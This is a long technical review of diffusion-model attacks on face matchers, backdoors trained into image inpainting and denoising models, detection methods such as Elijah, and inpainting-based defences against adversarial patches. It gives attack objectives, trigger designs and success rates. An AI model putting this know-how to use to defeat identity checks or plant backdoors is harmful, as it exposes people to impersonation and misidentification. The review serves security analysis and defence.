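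Now someone edits Ben's photo so that its embedding becomes (4, 5, −2), which has length 6.71. Its similarity with Anna's passport photo is 9/(3 × 6.71) = 0.45, so it passes as Anna. Its similarity with Ben's original photo is 18/(3 × 6.71) = 0.89, as high as the similarity between Anna's two pictures. The edited photo matches both people but is still much closer to Ben.

Real thresholds can be this low. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists thresholds for four openly available matchers: 0.167 for IR152, 0.241 for IRSE50, 0.302 for MobileFace and 0.409 for FaceNet. At these thresholds, each matcher should wrongly accept 1% of pairs of different people. Low thresholds work because unrelated faces usually have similarities near zero. The values aren't comparable between matchers because each network spreads faces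 out differently.

### Four diffusion-based attacks

Diffusion-based attacks regenerate part or all of a face, using a face matcher's gradient to push the embedding towards a chosen person or away from the real one. This is classifier guidance with a matcher in place of the classifier. The diffusion model serves to keep the result looking like an ordinary photograph, whereas attacks that add noise directly to the pixels tend to leave visible traces.

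The four methods below all aim at a chosen person, called the target. In the main tests, the researchers computed each change with three of the matchers above and then tried the picture on the fourth, which stood in for a black-box system.

The oldest of these methods is also the closest to ordinary inpainting. *Adv-Diffusion* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion to regenerate the surroundings of the face, such as hair, accessories and background, with the eyes, nose and mouth as context. People recognise each other mostly by these central features, but matchers also use the rest of the picture. The researchers took 1,000 photographs from each of two portrait collections, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, and assigned each photograph to one of five targets. Letting the model change more of the picture raised success against FaceNet on FFHQ from 32.2% to 40.4%,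 but it also altered the photographs badly, cutting the signal-to-noise ratio from 27.5 to 14.4 decibels.

Wang and colleagues present their 2025 method, DiffAIM, as privacy protection. The model regenerates the whole picture from a noisy version of the original, with a penalty for changing the structure of the face. Because it uses no mask, it isn't strictly completion. They tested it on 1,000 CelebA-HQ photographs and 332 from LADN, a collection with varied makeup, using four targets. The average success rate was 86.1%.

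*Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) does roughly the reverse of Adv-Diffusion. It regenerates the face itself inside a soft-edged mask and blends it back into the original photograph, training a small set of add-on weights for each pair of people. On 1,000 pairs from each of FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, again with five targets per collection, success averaged 85.9%. *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026), published a month later, drops the mask and regenerates the whole frame to avoid visible edges around the face. Its reported success averaged 84.9% on the same collections.

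The table gives success rates on CelebA-HQ, the only dataset common to all four methods. The last three columns measure picture quality. PSNR is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, and SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, where 1 means the images are identical. Lower FID is better.

| Method | IR152 | IRSE50 | MobileFace | FaceNet | PSNR | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
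| Unaltered photos (Adv-TGD test) | 2.1% | 5.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% | – | – | – |
| Adv-Diffusion | 53.3% | 84.1% | 73.0% | 36.8% | 29.0 | 0.80 | 15.5 |
| DiffAIM | 84.9% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 79.7% | 27.7 | 0.81 | 15.6 |
| Adv-TGD | 90.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% | 63.4% | 28.2 | 0.98 | 25.9 |
| DiffAttack | 89.5% | 93.7% | 95.0% | 62.6% | 24.5 | 0.96 | 27.6 |

### How far to trust the numbers

The first row shows that some strangers match even without an attack. The threshold should let through about 1% of them, but MobileFace accepted 13.6%. Each collection has only five targets, so one target who resembles many other people could account for this.

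FaceNet was the hardest matcher to fool in all four studies, possibly because its design differs most from the other three. An attacker who doesn't know which matcher a real system uses should probably expect results closer to those for FaceNet than to the averages.

I would not treat DiffAttack as a second confirmation of Adv-TGD.

 

Each of DiffAttack's eight success rates equals the matching Adv-TGD rate multiplied by 0.98785, correct to two decimal places. Eight separate measurements would almost never share the same ratio. The rates also don't fit the stated sample of 1,000 pairs, because 62.63% of 1,000 is 626.3. The two papers also report different results for older methods. For example, they list the same FID and SSIM for DiffAIM, but one lists a PSNR of 24.39 and the other 25.39.

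Which method is best depends on whose figures one uses. DiffAIM averages 90% on CelebA-HQ in its own paper, ahead of Adv-TGD's 86%, but only 82% in Ahmadieh and Karimian's comparison. The targets differed, which may be enough to explain the gap.

Adv-TGD pastes the new face into the original photograph, which raises its SSIM because much of the picture barely changes. More importantly, neither SSIM nor the other picture-quality scores measure whether a viewer would still recognise the person. Ahmadieh and Karimian found that Adv-TGD mostly alters shapes such as the jawline, and that the face gradually takes on the target's features. The success rate counts both completion errors, where the result looks like the target, and recognition errors, where viewers still see the original person.

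Only Liu and colleagues report asking people to judge the pictures. They showed 27 participants sets of three attacked pictures, each from a different method, and about 66% of the votes for the best one went to Adv-Diffusion. Because the vote only compared attacks with each other, it doesn't show whether people would have taken the picture for an untouched photo of the same person.

Three of the teams describe tests on commercial services. DiffAIM's pictures received average similarity scores of about 72 out of 100 from Face++ and 55 from Aliyun, so the changes carry over to systems whose workings are secret. But the researchers recorded only scores, not whether the services would have declared a match, and a score of 72 counts as a match only if the service's threshold is 72 or lower.

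### The case for privacy

Wang and colleagues argue that governments and companies can run face recognition on social media photographs to track what people do and whom they know. The people pictured usually haven't agreed to this and can't opt out. They would regain some control if they could post photographs in which their friends can recognise them but face recognition software can't.

This argument is good for scraped photographs but much weaker for identity checks. A person who opens a bank account knows that the bank will compare faces, and the comparison partly protects other people whose names an impostor might use. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's rules for such checks, require explicit informed consent before a service collects biometrics.

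The laboratory set-up also resembles photo search more than a bank's identity check, since the researchers gave the matcher a still image. Even so, the evidence that DiffAIM protects privacy is weaker than its success rate suggests, because the rate counts matches with the target, and a photograph can match both the target and the person it shows, as Ben's did.

The identification test comes closer to measuring whether an altered face hides its owner from a search engine. Wang and colleagues searched for 500 altered faces in a gallery that held another picture of each person, plus the four targets. The target came first in 35.0% of searches on average, ahead of the owner, and reached the top five in 84.2%. The published figures don't show how often the owner came first in the other 65%, which is what someone trying to hide would most need to know.

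Aiming at a real face may also make the search return an innocent person. The two men wrongly named after the Minneapolis shooting show the harm that misidentification can cause. A privacy tool could instead push the embedding away from the owner without aiming at anyone else. Neither approach protects photographs that a company has already collected.

### Restoring a face when the software knows whose it is

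Ordinary inpainters tend to fill a covered face with average-looking features. Santos, Santiago and Marques (2026), in *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models*, address this by giving the model the person's embedding along with the masked picture. Their system, ID-ControlNet, adds a trainable branch to Stable Diffusion's inpainter and keeps the original weights unchanged. The training rewards a restored face whose embedding is close to the one supplied, and closer to it than to that of another person chosen at random.

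The main test used CelebA-HQ portraits with the eyes covered, because hiding the eyes lowered similarity more than hiding the nose or mouth. Faces restored by the plain inpainter had an average similarity of 0.62 with the originals, and those restored by ID-ControlNet averaged 0.78. ArcFace measured this similarity, but it had also supplied ID-ControlNet's embeddings and guided its training, which favours that system. On another set of 960 masked pictures, scored with a different matcher, similarity rose from 0.385 to 0.611, so the gain doesn't seem specific to ArcFace.

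In these tests, the embedding came from the unmasked version of the same photograph, so the model had, in effect, a numerical description of the face it was supposed to reconstruct. That is reasonable for repairing a damaged family portrait, where the person's identity is already known. The completion networks that Mathai and colleagues tested in 2019 received no such description.

Santos and colleagues also name law enforcement and surveillance analysis as areas where faithful restoration matters for identification. There the method runs into a circle. An investigator with a picture of a masked stranger has no unmasked version, so the embedding would have to come from a suspect. Write $C$ for the masked picture and $e$ for the suspect's embedding. The match score on the restored face is then

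$$\cos\big(f(G(C,e)),\,e\big)$$

and training pushed the model to make precisely this kind of score high. The suspect's face goes in, and a face resembling the suspect comes out.

The strength of a match as evidence depends on how much more likely it is when the suspect is the person in the picture than when someone else is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restored faces match the suspect 95% of the time when the suspect is the person in the picture and 80% of the time when someone else is. A match then multiplies the odds that it is the suspect by 95/80, or about 1.2. If the odds were 1 to 100 before, they are now 1.2 to 100. A jury looking at two nearly identical faces would probably treat the match as much stronger evidence than that.

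In their own demonstration, the researchers took photographs of three celebrities with covered eyes and restored each face with each of the three embeddings. Different embeddings could produce substantially different faces from the same photograph. The similarity was highest when the embedding belonged to the person in the picture, so the visible part of the face still has some influence. But an investigator can compare that visible part with the suspect directly, and the restored eyes add nothing to that comparison.

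### What a real identity check adds

In a remote identity check, an applicant typically photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie, and the service compares the two faces. The four attack papers test only that comparison, in the laboratory, at a false match rate of 1 in 100. NIST requires a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, which means a higher threshold. If the threshold in the example rose from 0.41 to 0.5, Ben's edited photo would fail and Anna's selfie would still pass. None of the papers reports success at NIST's rate, so they don't show how many of the attacks would still work.

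The service must also capture the document live, to confirm that it is physically present and isn't an edited digital copy. For the selfie, NIST requires a liveness test, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera and not a printout, a screen or a mask. The test must let through fewer than 7% of impostors' attempts. At 7% per attempt, someone who could try ten times independently would have about a 52% chance ($1-0.93^{10}$) of succeeding at least once. NIST's recommendation to monitor how often people try is therefore important.

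The US Department of Homeland Security has been testing commercial products for each of these steps. Face comparison did best, with 10 of 16 systems meeting all the minimum requirements for matching a selfie to a document, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that document checks did worst, as only one of seven systems met the security target and none was robust.

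Liveness tests fell in between, and how well one protects a bank depends heavily on which test the bank bought. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers results from 18 systems. Three of the six that ask the user to do something met the minimum for catching attacks, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Another system caught every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly over the limit. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier round, four systems stopped every attack, while one had an error rate of 88% on screens and printouts. The median error rate was 2%.

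A liveness test checks for fakes in front of the camera. An injection attack inserts the false picture into the data stream after the camera, which is the more natural route for a picture that exists only as a file. NIST acknowledges that comparing faces doesn't prevent injection attacks, and that live capture and liveness tests make them harder but don't cover every case. Its rules therefore also require services to look for signs that the picture didn't come from a real camera, and to analyse everything an applicant submits for traces of manipulation. Staff who conduct the check by video must add unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move.

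These requirements are recent. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against NIST's rules, published its criteria for identity proofing only in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. None of the attack papers tested an altered face against a complete check with live capture, a liveness test and a document.

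## Completion models with hidden behaviour trained in

Someone who controls a completion model's weights can train a backdoor into the model long before anyone submits a picture. The model then fills holes normally unless a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the visible pixels. Markpainting, by contrast, requires finding a weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with.

### Training one model to do two things

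The attacker trains on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples. *GoodDiffusion* (2026), which is about copyright protection for diffusion models, writes the general objective as a weighted sum of two losses. For inpainting, the losses in Li, Ma and Cheng's *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) turn it into

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=(1-\pi)\;\mathbb{E}\big\lVert z-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,c,\,M,\,p)\big\rVert^2+\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big\lVert z-\epsilon_\theta(y_t,\,c+\delta,\,M,\,p)\big\rVert^2$$

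Here $c=(1-M)\odot x$ is the context, $\delta$ is the trigger, $y$ is the picture the attacker wants, and $x_t$ and $y_t$ are $x$ and $y$ with noise $z$ mixed in. The poison rate $\pi$ is the share of training given to the backdoor.

The first term is ordinary inpainting training, in which the network learns to recover the noise in a photograph from that photograph's own context. In the second term, the network might receive a noisy picture of a hat together with the context of a street scene that carries the trigger. Nothing in the street scene suggests a hat, so the network can do well only by learning to associate the trigger with a hat. The first term penalises it for painting hats into street scenes that lack the trigger.

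### Early tests on inpainting

The first backdoor attack on diffusion models was BadDiffusion, which Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, built for a model with no separate input for the context. They put the trigger into the noising process itself:

$$x'_t=\alpha_t\,y+(1-\alpha_t)\,r+\sigma_t z$$

where $r$ is a picture with the trigger stamped on it. As $t$ rises, the target $y$ fades out and $r$ fades in beneath the noise. A network that learns to run this process backwards turns noisy pictures with the trigger into $y$.

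Most of their tests generated pictures from pure noise, but one covered restoration. They took 2,048 photographs, each 32 pixels wide, and damaged them by adding noise, removing lines or removing a box. Only the last two leave a hole to fill. The model had trained on data that was 10% poisoned, with a stop sign as the trigger. It repaired the damaged pictures normally, but produced the target picture when the stop sign was present. The standard stop sign was conspicuous, at 14 pixels wide.

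The usual quality check, FID, would not have exposed this model. In tests of generation with the stop sign trigger and 10% poisoned data, the backdoored models had FID scores between 7.4 and 7.8, which are lower, and so better, than the 14.8 of the clean model they started from.

Chou and colleagues conclude that 5% poisoned data is enough in most cases, which seems overstated. With a grey box as the trigger and a hat as the target, the output's structural similarity to the hat was 0.31 with 5% poisoned data and 0.97 with 10%. The attack also depended on the original sampling method. When they switched to a faster sampler, the squared error between output and target rose from 0.009 to 0.128 in one test, close to the clean model's 0.148. According to *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a paper on detecting such backdoors, a later attack, VillanDiffusion, works across different samplers.

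Li, Ma and Cheng used a trigger that is hard to see and attacked a true inpainter, which takes a blanked picture, a mask and a text prompt. A small second network produces a different faint perturbation for each picture. The perturbation is zero inside the hole, where any change would stand out against the blank. Training alternates between the two networks, holding one fixed while the other learns. The trigger network learns to produce perturbations that make the inpainter generate the target, and the inpainter trains on the weighted objective above. The masks vary throughout training so that the backdoor doesn't depend on one hole.

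Planting this backdoor took about 30 minutes on a single graphics card, using roughly 10,000 photographs at 64 × 64 pixels. Without the trigger, the backdoored model's FID was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the clean model, and their LPIPS scores were the same. When the trigger was present, the backdoored model drew a hat regardless of the prompt. If the software pasted the original pixels back around the hole, only the part of the hat inside the hole would remain.

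### A denoiser that misleads the next model

A hat in the middle of a street is a conspicuous completion error, and a recogniser that reports a hat has read the picture correctly. A more dangerous backdoor would produce a normal-looking picture that the recogniser misreads. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *I2I Backdoor*, built one into networks that remove noise from photographs, a common step before classification. (This is Wenbo Jiang's team, not the one behind the carrier attack.)

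They assume that the attacker supplies the denoiser but knows nothing about the recogniser that will read its output. The attack has three steps:

1. Find a single perturbation $u$ that makes a classifier go wrong on most pictures. The program works through a small set of photographs. Whenever $u$ fails to change the label of one, it finds the smallest extra change that does, adds this to $u$ and trims the result to a fixed limit. The team used ResNet-152 for this step.
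2. Find a trigger $t$ that already pushes the denoiser some way towards the desired output. This search uses ten pictures and changes no pixel value by more than 15/255.
3. Train the denoiser $F$ to clean ordinary pictures, and to add $u$ when the trigger is present.

If $x$ is a clean photograph and $x_n$ its noisy version, the loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert F(x_n)-x\rVert_2+\lVert F(x_n+t)-(x+u)\rVert_2$$

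The two terms can pull the weights in opposite directions. When their gradients $g_m$ (the main task) and $g_b$ (the backdoor) point more than 90 degrees apart, the program removes the part of $g_b$ that works against $g_m$:

$$g_b\leftarrow g_b-\frac{g_b\cdot g_m}{\lVert g_m\rVert^2}\,g_m$$

For example, if $g_m=(1,0)$ and $g_b=(-1,2)$, the backdoor's gradient becomes $(0,2)$. It can still teach the second task but no longer undoes the first.

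The choice of trigger mattered for the same reason. In a related test, where the backdoor produced a fixed picture, using a visible corner patch as the trigger reduced one denoiser's similarity score on clean pictures from 0.91 to 0.75. With the computed trigger, the score was 0.92.

Jiang and colleagues built the backdoor into five denoising networks and ran three classifiers and three object detectors on the networks' outputs. For the detectors, they computed $u$ on a fourth detector, designing it to add boxes around objects that weren't there. The table shows the range of success rates across the five denoisers. The last column is for recognisers trained on adversarial examples with a budget of 4/255.

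| Recogniser | Task | Ordinary version | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Classification | 72.5–72.8% | 35.9–38.6% |
| VGG19 | Classification | 80.7–85.9% | 42.3–46.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | Classification | 74.7–75.6% | 39.5–42.2% |
| MobileNetv2-YOLOv3 | Detection | 80.6–87.2% | 57.6–60.2% |
| Darknet53-YOLOv3 | Detection | 77.1–83.6% | 52.3–56.0% |
| EfficientNet-YOLOv3 | Detection | 68.0–72.1% | 44.6–50.2% |

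On pictures without the trigger, the backdoor lowered classifiers' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The detectors' precision scores fell by up to 3.8 points, though with one denoiser they all rose. A customer testing the whole system on ordinary photographs would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

The rates for ResNet50 are almost identical across five quite different denoisers. This suggests that each one learned to reproduce $u$ faithfully, and that the remaining failures occurred because $u$ did not transfer to the new classifier.

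These success rates need to be compared with a baseline, though. Even on clean pictures, ResNet50 was wrong about 29% of the time after denoising, and there is no figure for triggered pictures that went through an untampered denoiser. If the success rate counts every wrong label, the backdoor added roughly 44 percentage points for ResNet50, which is still a strong attack. On the same assumption, the adversarially trained classifiers resisted the attack much better than the table suggests. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 2.8 points, so ResNet50 would have been wrong about 31% of the time without the backdoor, which raised this to between 36% and 39%. However, the stated goal is to change the label the classifier gives the noise-free picture. By that measure, the baseline would be lower and more of the remaining errors would be due to the attack.

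The attack on classifiers succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so these results don't show that an attacker could choose which one it gives. The attack on detectors only adds false objects, and hiding a real one would take a different $u$. The researchers measured how visible the trigger was (an LPIPS distance of about 0.04 on ImageNet pictures), but not how visible $u$ was in the denoised output. The errors count as recognition errors only if a person would still see the original scene in that output.

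Compressing pictures before they reach the denoiser looks like a poor defence, because it damaged normal denoising more than the backdoor. However, Jiang and colleagues tested this only on the version that outputs a fixed picture. In a variant that used the backdoor to carry secret pictures, similarity to the hidden picture fell only from 0.989 to 0.942 when they reduced the compression quality from 100% to 40%. They didn't compress the denoiser's output, which would contain $u$. That test would be more useful, because JPEG compression weakens many faint perturbations, including markpainting's.

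### From a denoiser to a filled hole

These results are for denoising. Extending them to inpainting is an inference, though the training objective would allow it. Li, Ma and Cheng used one fixed target picture $y$, but an attacker could replace it with $x+M\odot u$, the correct photograph with a perturbation inside the hole. The inpainter would then learn to fill the hole plausibly in pictures that contain the trigger, while adding a perturbation that misleads a recogniser.

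A backdoor in an inpainter could alter less of the picture than one in a denoiser if the software pastes the original context back, because only changes inside the hole would survive. When the hole covers a tenth of a 256 × 256 picture, the perturbation can alter about 20,000 of the 196,608 colour values. The attacker might then need larger changes, which people could notice. Editors that work without a mask generate every pixel, so a backdoor in one of them could alter the whole picture, as it could in a denoiser.

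The attacker could also train an inpainter to paint a convincing bicycle whenever the trigger appears. That would be a completion error, so adversarial training of the recogniser wouldn't help.

A direct test would compare the recogniser's errors on pictures completed by a backdoored inpainter and by an untampered one, each with and without the trigger. The untampered inpainter is a control, because the trigger, like a markpainting perturbation, might confuse the recogniser by itself.

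### Finding and removing a backdoor

Training a suspect model further on clean pictures often fails to remove a backdoor. Jiang and colleagues trained a model with their fixed-picture backdoor for 50 more rounds on clean pictures, using a tenth of the original amount of data, and the backdoor still worked almost perfectly. Clean pictures contain no trigger, so training on them does little to change the network's response to one.

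An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, instead try to recover the trigger from the weights. They noticed that the three attacks then known on diffusion models all shift the average of the starting noise, and that the network has to carry this shift through the sampling steps. With ordinary noise $z$ as input, the network's predictions average out to zero. With a trigger added, a backdoored network's average prediction moves in proportion to the trigger. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern $\tau$ that minimises

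$$\Big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z+\tau,\,T)\big]-\lambda\tau\,\Big\rVert$$

where $T$ is the first sampling step and $\lambda$ is set to 0.5. The search needs the weights but no photographs.

Elijah then adds $\tau$ to 16 samples of noise and generates a picture from each. A backdoored model tends to produce 16 near-copies of the attacker's target, so the average difference between pairs is small. A clean model's pictures differ more and are often noisy. Across 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, Elijah used the difference between pictures and their noisiness to identify backdoors with 98% to 100% accuracy, depending on the attack and the type of model.

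To remove the backdoor, the program keeps a frozen copy of the network, $\epsilon_f$, and retrains the original with

$$\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z+\tau)-\epsilon_f(z)\big\rVert+\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z)-\epsilon_f(z)\big\rVert+\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$$

The first term trains the network to treat noise with the trigger like noise without it. The second preserves the network's normal behaviour. The third is ordinary training on clean pictures, which the suspect model can generate itself. The first two terms alone disabled the original trigger within 20 updates, but the search could then find another pattern that produced the target. With all three, the backdoor's success rate fell by 99% on average, while FID rose by about 3%.

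An and colleagues also tested Elijah on BadDiffusion's inpainting model. They report that it detected the backdoor and removed it completely, with almost no loss of inpainting ability, but they give no figures.

Elijah's assumptions limit what it can find. Li and colleagues report that it was entirely ineffective against their invisible triggers. If that result covers their inpainter, Elijah probably failed because it searches the starting noise, while their trigger is in the visible pixels. Elijah would also have trouble with a backdoor that added $u$ to otherwise normal pictures. The 16 test pictures would show different scenes, so they wouldn't look like copies of one target even if the search found the right trigger.

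*Parasite* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also removes the fixed target. It attacks Stable Diffusion in image-to-image mode, where the user supplies a starting picture and a prompt. The attacker hides the desired output in the starting picture by slightly changing its frequency components, the same kind of data that JPEG stores. The model learns to reveal whatever picture is hidden, so the attacker can choose a new one each time. For Chinese characters that were not in the training data, the attack worked in 97.6% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.1% on the popular model Realistic Vision. One pass through the training data was enough to plant the backdoor.

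Elijah and a newer detector, TERD, found none of these backdoors. This is a serious gap in Elijah's coverage, but the test used versions of only two base models and a type of attack that Elijah wasn't designed for.

Parasite's method may not carry over easily to masked completion. The editing strength sets how much of the starting picture the model replaces with noise. The hidden picture came through clearly at a strength of 0.2, blended into the background at 0.4 and 0.6, and disappeared above 0.8. An ordinary inpainter starts the hole from pure noise, so the message would have to come from the visible area around it. Chen and colleagues also warn of errors in segmentation and object detection, but their experiments measure only the generated pictures.

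### Who could plant one

The papers mostly imagine a supplier who publishes a tampered model and a customer who downloads it. Chou and colleagues point to Waifu Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion that a third party fine-tuned and released, to show how normal it is to use models from third parties. They don't suggest that anyone tampered with it. An and colleagues describe a hypothetical start-up that takes a model from the sharing site Hugging Face, adapts it and sells access. Since fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place, the start-up might pass it on to its own customers without knowing.

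An attacker may not need to distribute a whole model. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes attacks that use DreamBooth or textual inversion, two ways of teaching an image model a new subject from a few pictures. It also describes EvilEdit, which changes a small number of weights directly and requires no training or data. Researchers developed these attacks mainly for models that generate pictures from text, so a backdoor in an add-on for an inpainter is plausible but would extend that work.

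Someone who contributes training data could also plant a backdoor. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) describes doing this to an editing model with poisoned examples, using an invisible watermark from a ready-made program as the trigger. A team that trains its own editor on outside pictures is therefore still at risk, even if it never downloads weights.

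An attacker who plants a backdoor must also get its trigger into the pictures. This is easy on a service that accepts uploads, and the person who submits the picture need not be the one who altered the model. It is harder when all the pictures come from the operator's own cameras, because a faint pattern would have to survive being photographed. Chou and colleagues used software-drawn glasses as the trigger for a model that generates faces. They didn't test real glasses, which someone could wear in front of a camera without attracting attention.

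Finding a backdoor doesn't prove that someone meant harm, since it could also serve as a mark of ownership, as Li, Ma and Cheng propose. A company that suspects a competitor of copying its inpainter could send it 50 pictures containing the trigger and check whether the outputs show the hat. In their test, the average squared error between the output and the hat was 0.02 for the marked model and 0.45 for an unmarked one. A customer who found such a mark would have to rely on the supplier's explanation of its purpose.

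## Completion as a defence against adversarial patches, and its limits

Completion can also protect a recogniser. An adversarial patch is a small area of a picture, such as a printed sticker, where the attacker can change the pixels by any amount. Because the patch covers only one area, a defender can cut it out, fill the hole using the rest of the picture and pass the result to the recogniser.

Sharma, Munz and Narayan (2023), in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*, built a simple version:

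1. Divide a 224 × 224 picture into 64 blocks. In each colour channel, measure how much neighbouring pixels differ within each block. Patches tend to be busy, so they score high.
2. Blank out every block that scores above $Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the scores a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking.
3. Fill the blanks with a generative network.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

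Accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 42.4% to 60.1%, averaged over ten patches and six classifiers. It fell from 69.9% to 66.7% on clean pictures, probably because some harmless regions are as visually busy as a patch.

In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, Chen and Wei (2023) trained the network that locates the patch together with the one that fills it in. On traffic signs, they report an average accuracy gain of 57% over no defence, compared with 37% for the best earlier methods.

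### Two early defences

Completion also served as a defence against faint perturbations spread over the whole picture. *CIIDefence* (Gupta and Rahtu, 2019) inpaints only the small areas that most influence the classifier's top predictions, because much of a perturbation's effect comes from those areas. It combines inpainting with a denoising step, and the combination is deliberately designed so that gradients cannot be computed through it.

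Themis, the detector that Zuo and Zeng (2020) describe in *Erase and Restore*, only detects attacks. It erases a random 10% of the pixels, restores them with a non-learned inpainting algorithm, and repeats this several times. A small classifier then compares the recogniser's outputs on the original and restored images.

In a test on 1,000 small pictures, erasing 5% to 15% of the pixels without restoring them cut accuracy from 100% to between 24% and 36%. Restoring the pixels raised accuracy to between 90.5% and 96.6%. The same treatment reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 3.1% and 7.1%.

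On ImageNet, one version of Themis caught 98.4% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.4% of clean pictures. At those rates, if one picture in 1,000 is an attack, it would raise about 14 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### DIFFender

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, first tried DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, and found that it didn't work. The patch survived a little noise, and enough noise to destroy it also degraded the rest of the picture. At a level in between, repeated denoising gave similar results over most of the picture but different results at the patch, perhaps because the patch resembled nothing in the model's training data.

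Their defence, DIFFender, uses this disagreement to find the patch. It adds noise, then estimates the clean picture in a single step, once with a prompt such as "adversarial" ($x_a$) and once with an empty prompt ($x_b$). It repeats this three times and thresholds the average difference:

$$\hat{M}=\text{threshold}\Big(\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big|x_a^{i}-x_b^{i}\big|\Big)$$

The defence smooths and slightly enlarges the mask, then fills the masked area with Stable Diffusion's inpainter. The researchers tuned the prompts on just eight attacked pictures.

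The table shows the accuracy of the Inception-v3 classifier on 512 pictures that it classified correctly without an attack. AdvP and LaVAN cover 5% of the picture with a computed pattern in a random place. RHDE uses realistic stickers, such as cartoons, and searches for the most damaging position. SAC and Jedi are older patch defences.

| Defence | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
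| None | 100.0% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 39.8% |
| DiffPure | 65.2% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 44.9% |
| SAC | 92.8% | 84.2% | 65.2% | 41.0% |
| Jedi | 92.2% | 67.6% | 20.3% | 47.7% |
| DIFFender, hole left blank | 86.3% | 84.0% | 66.8% | 48.0% |
| DIFFender | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% | 53.5% |

Most of the protection comes from cutting the patch out. Against AdvP, DIFFender reaches 84.0% accuracy with the hole left blank, and filling it adds only 4.3 points. Wei and colleagues credit the filling with recovering content that the patch had covered. By the information argument, filling can't recover anything that the context doesn't already imply, but it does help the classifier by removing the blank hole, since such holes were rare in its training data.

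Realistic stickers are the hardest to deal with because the method depends on the patch standing out. Dutta and Zhang (2025) attribute this weakness to DIFFender and other defences, and exploit it in *IAP*. They look for a spot that is important to the classifier's decision and has enough texture to hide large changes, then alter the pixels while keeping their base colours. They report that these nearly invisible patches made several leading defences ineffective.

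The defence can also cause errors when there is no attack. On 128 infrared pictures, the detector YOLOv3 found every pedestrian without a defence, but the original DIFFender made it fail on 42.2% of them. Infrared pictures made up only a small part of the diffusion model's training data. A version adapted to infrared reduced the failures to 7.0%. It also cut the success rate of one infrared patch attack from 84.4% to 14.8%, and of another from 89.1% to 10.2%.

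### DisPatch

DisPatch, from Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, regenerates the whole picture before looking for the patch. It lays a 32 × 32 checkerboard $M$ over the picture. One pass fills the white squares using the black ones as context, and the other does the reverse:

$$\tilde{x}=M\odot G\big((1-M)\odot x,\,M\big)+(1-M)\odot G\big(M\odot x,\,1-M\big)$$

The program then measures how much each pixel changed, sorts the pixels into two groups, and replaces only the group that changed more. This sorting needs no preset threshold, but it always produces a group to replace, even in a clean picture.

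Ma and colleagues tested DisPatch with three object detectors on photographs in which every person carried a patch. It raised the detectors' average score for mean average precision, a detection measure between 0 and 1, from 0.686 to 0.893. On clean pictures, the score rose from 0.939 to 0.951, but another measure, average recall, fell from 0.718 to 0.705. The researchers think the clean score improved because the inpainter and the detectors had trained on the same photo collection, so regenerating the pictures made them more like the detectors' training data.

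DisPatch was also tested on video of a person wearing a printed patch. Indoors, the attack on YOLOv3 succeeded in 99% of frames without a defence and 20% with DisPatch. Outdoors, DisPatch reduced the success rate from 80–100% to 17–26%. It was less effective against patches that make a detector report objects that aren't there, reducing their success rate from 42.4% to 24.8%. Processing takes about a third of a second per picture, which is fine for recorded video but slow for use in a car.

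### When the attacker knows about the defence

An attack computed on an unprotected recogniser says little about what happens once attackers learn of the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker includes the defence $T$ in the calculation:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big]$$

This requires a gradient through $T$, which some defences block. Suppose $T$ masks a pixel when its difference score exceeds 0.5. Raising the score from 0.40 to 0.41 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the attacker's program stops. Raising it to 0.51 would change the mask, so a successful attack may still exist. An attacker can search for one using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the real threshold in the forward pass but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient.

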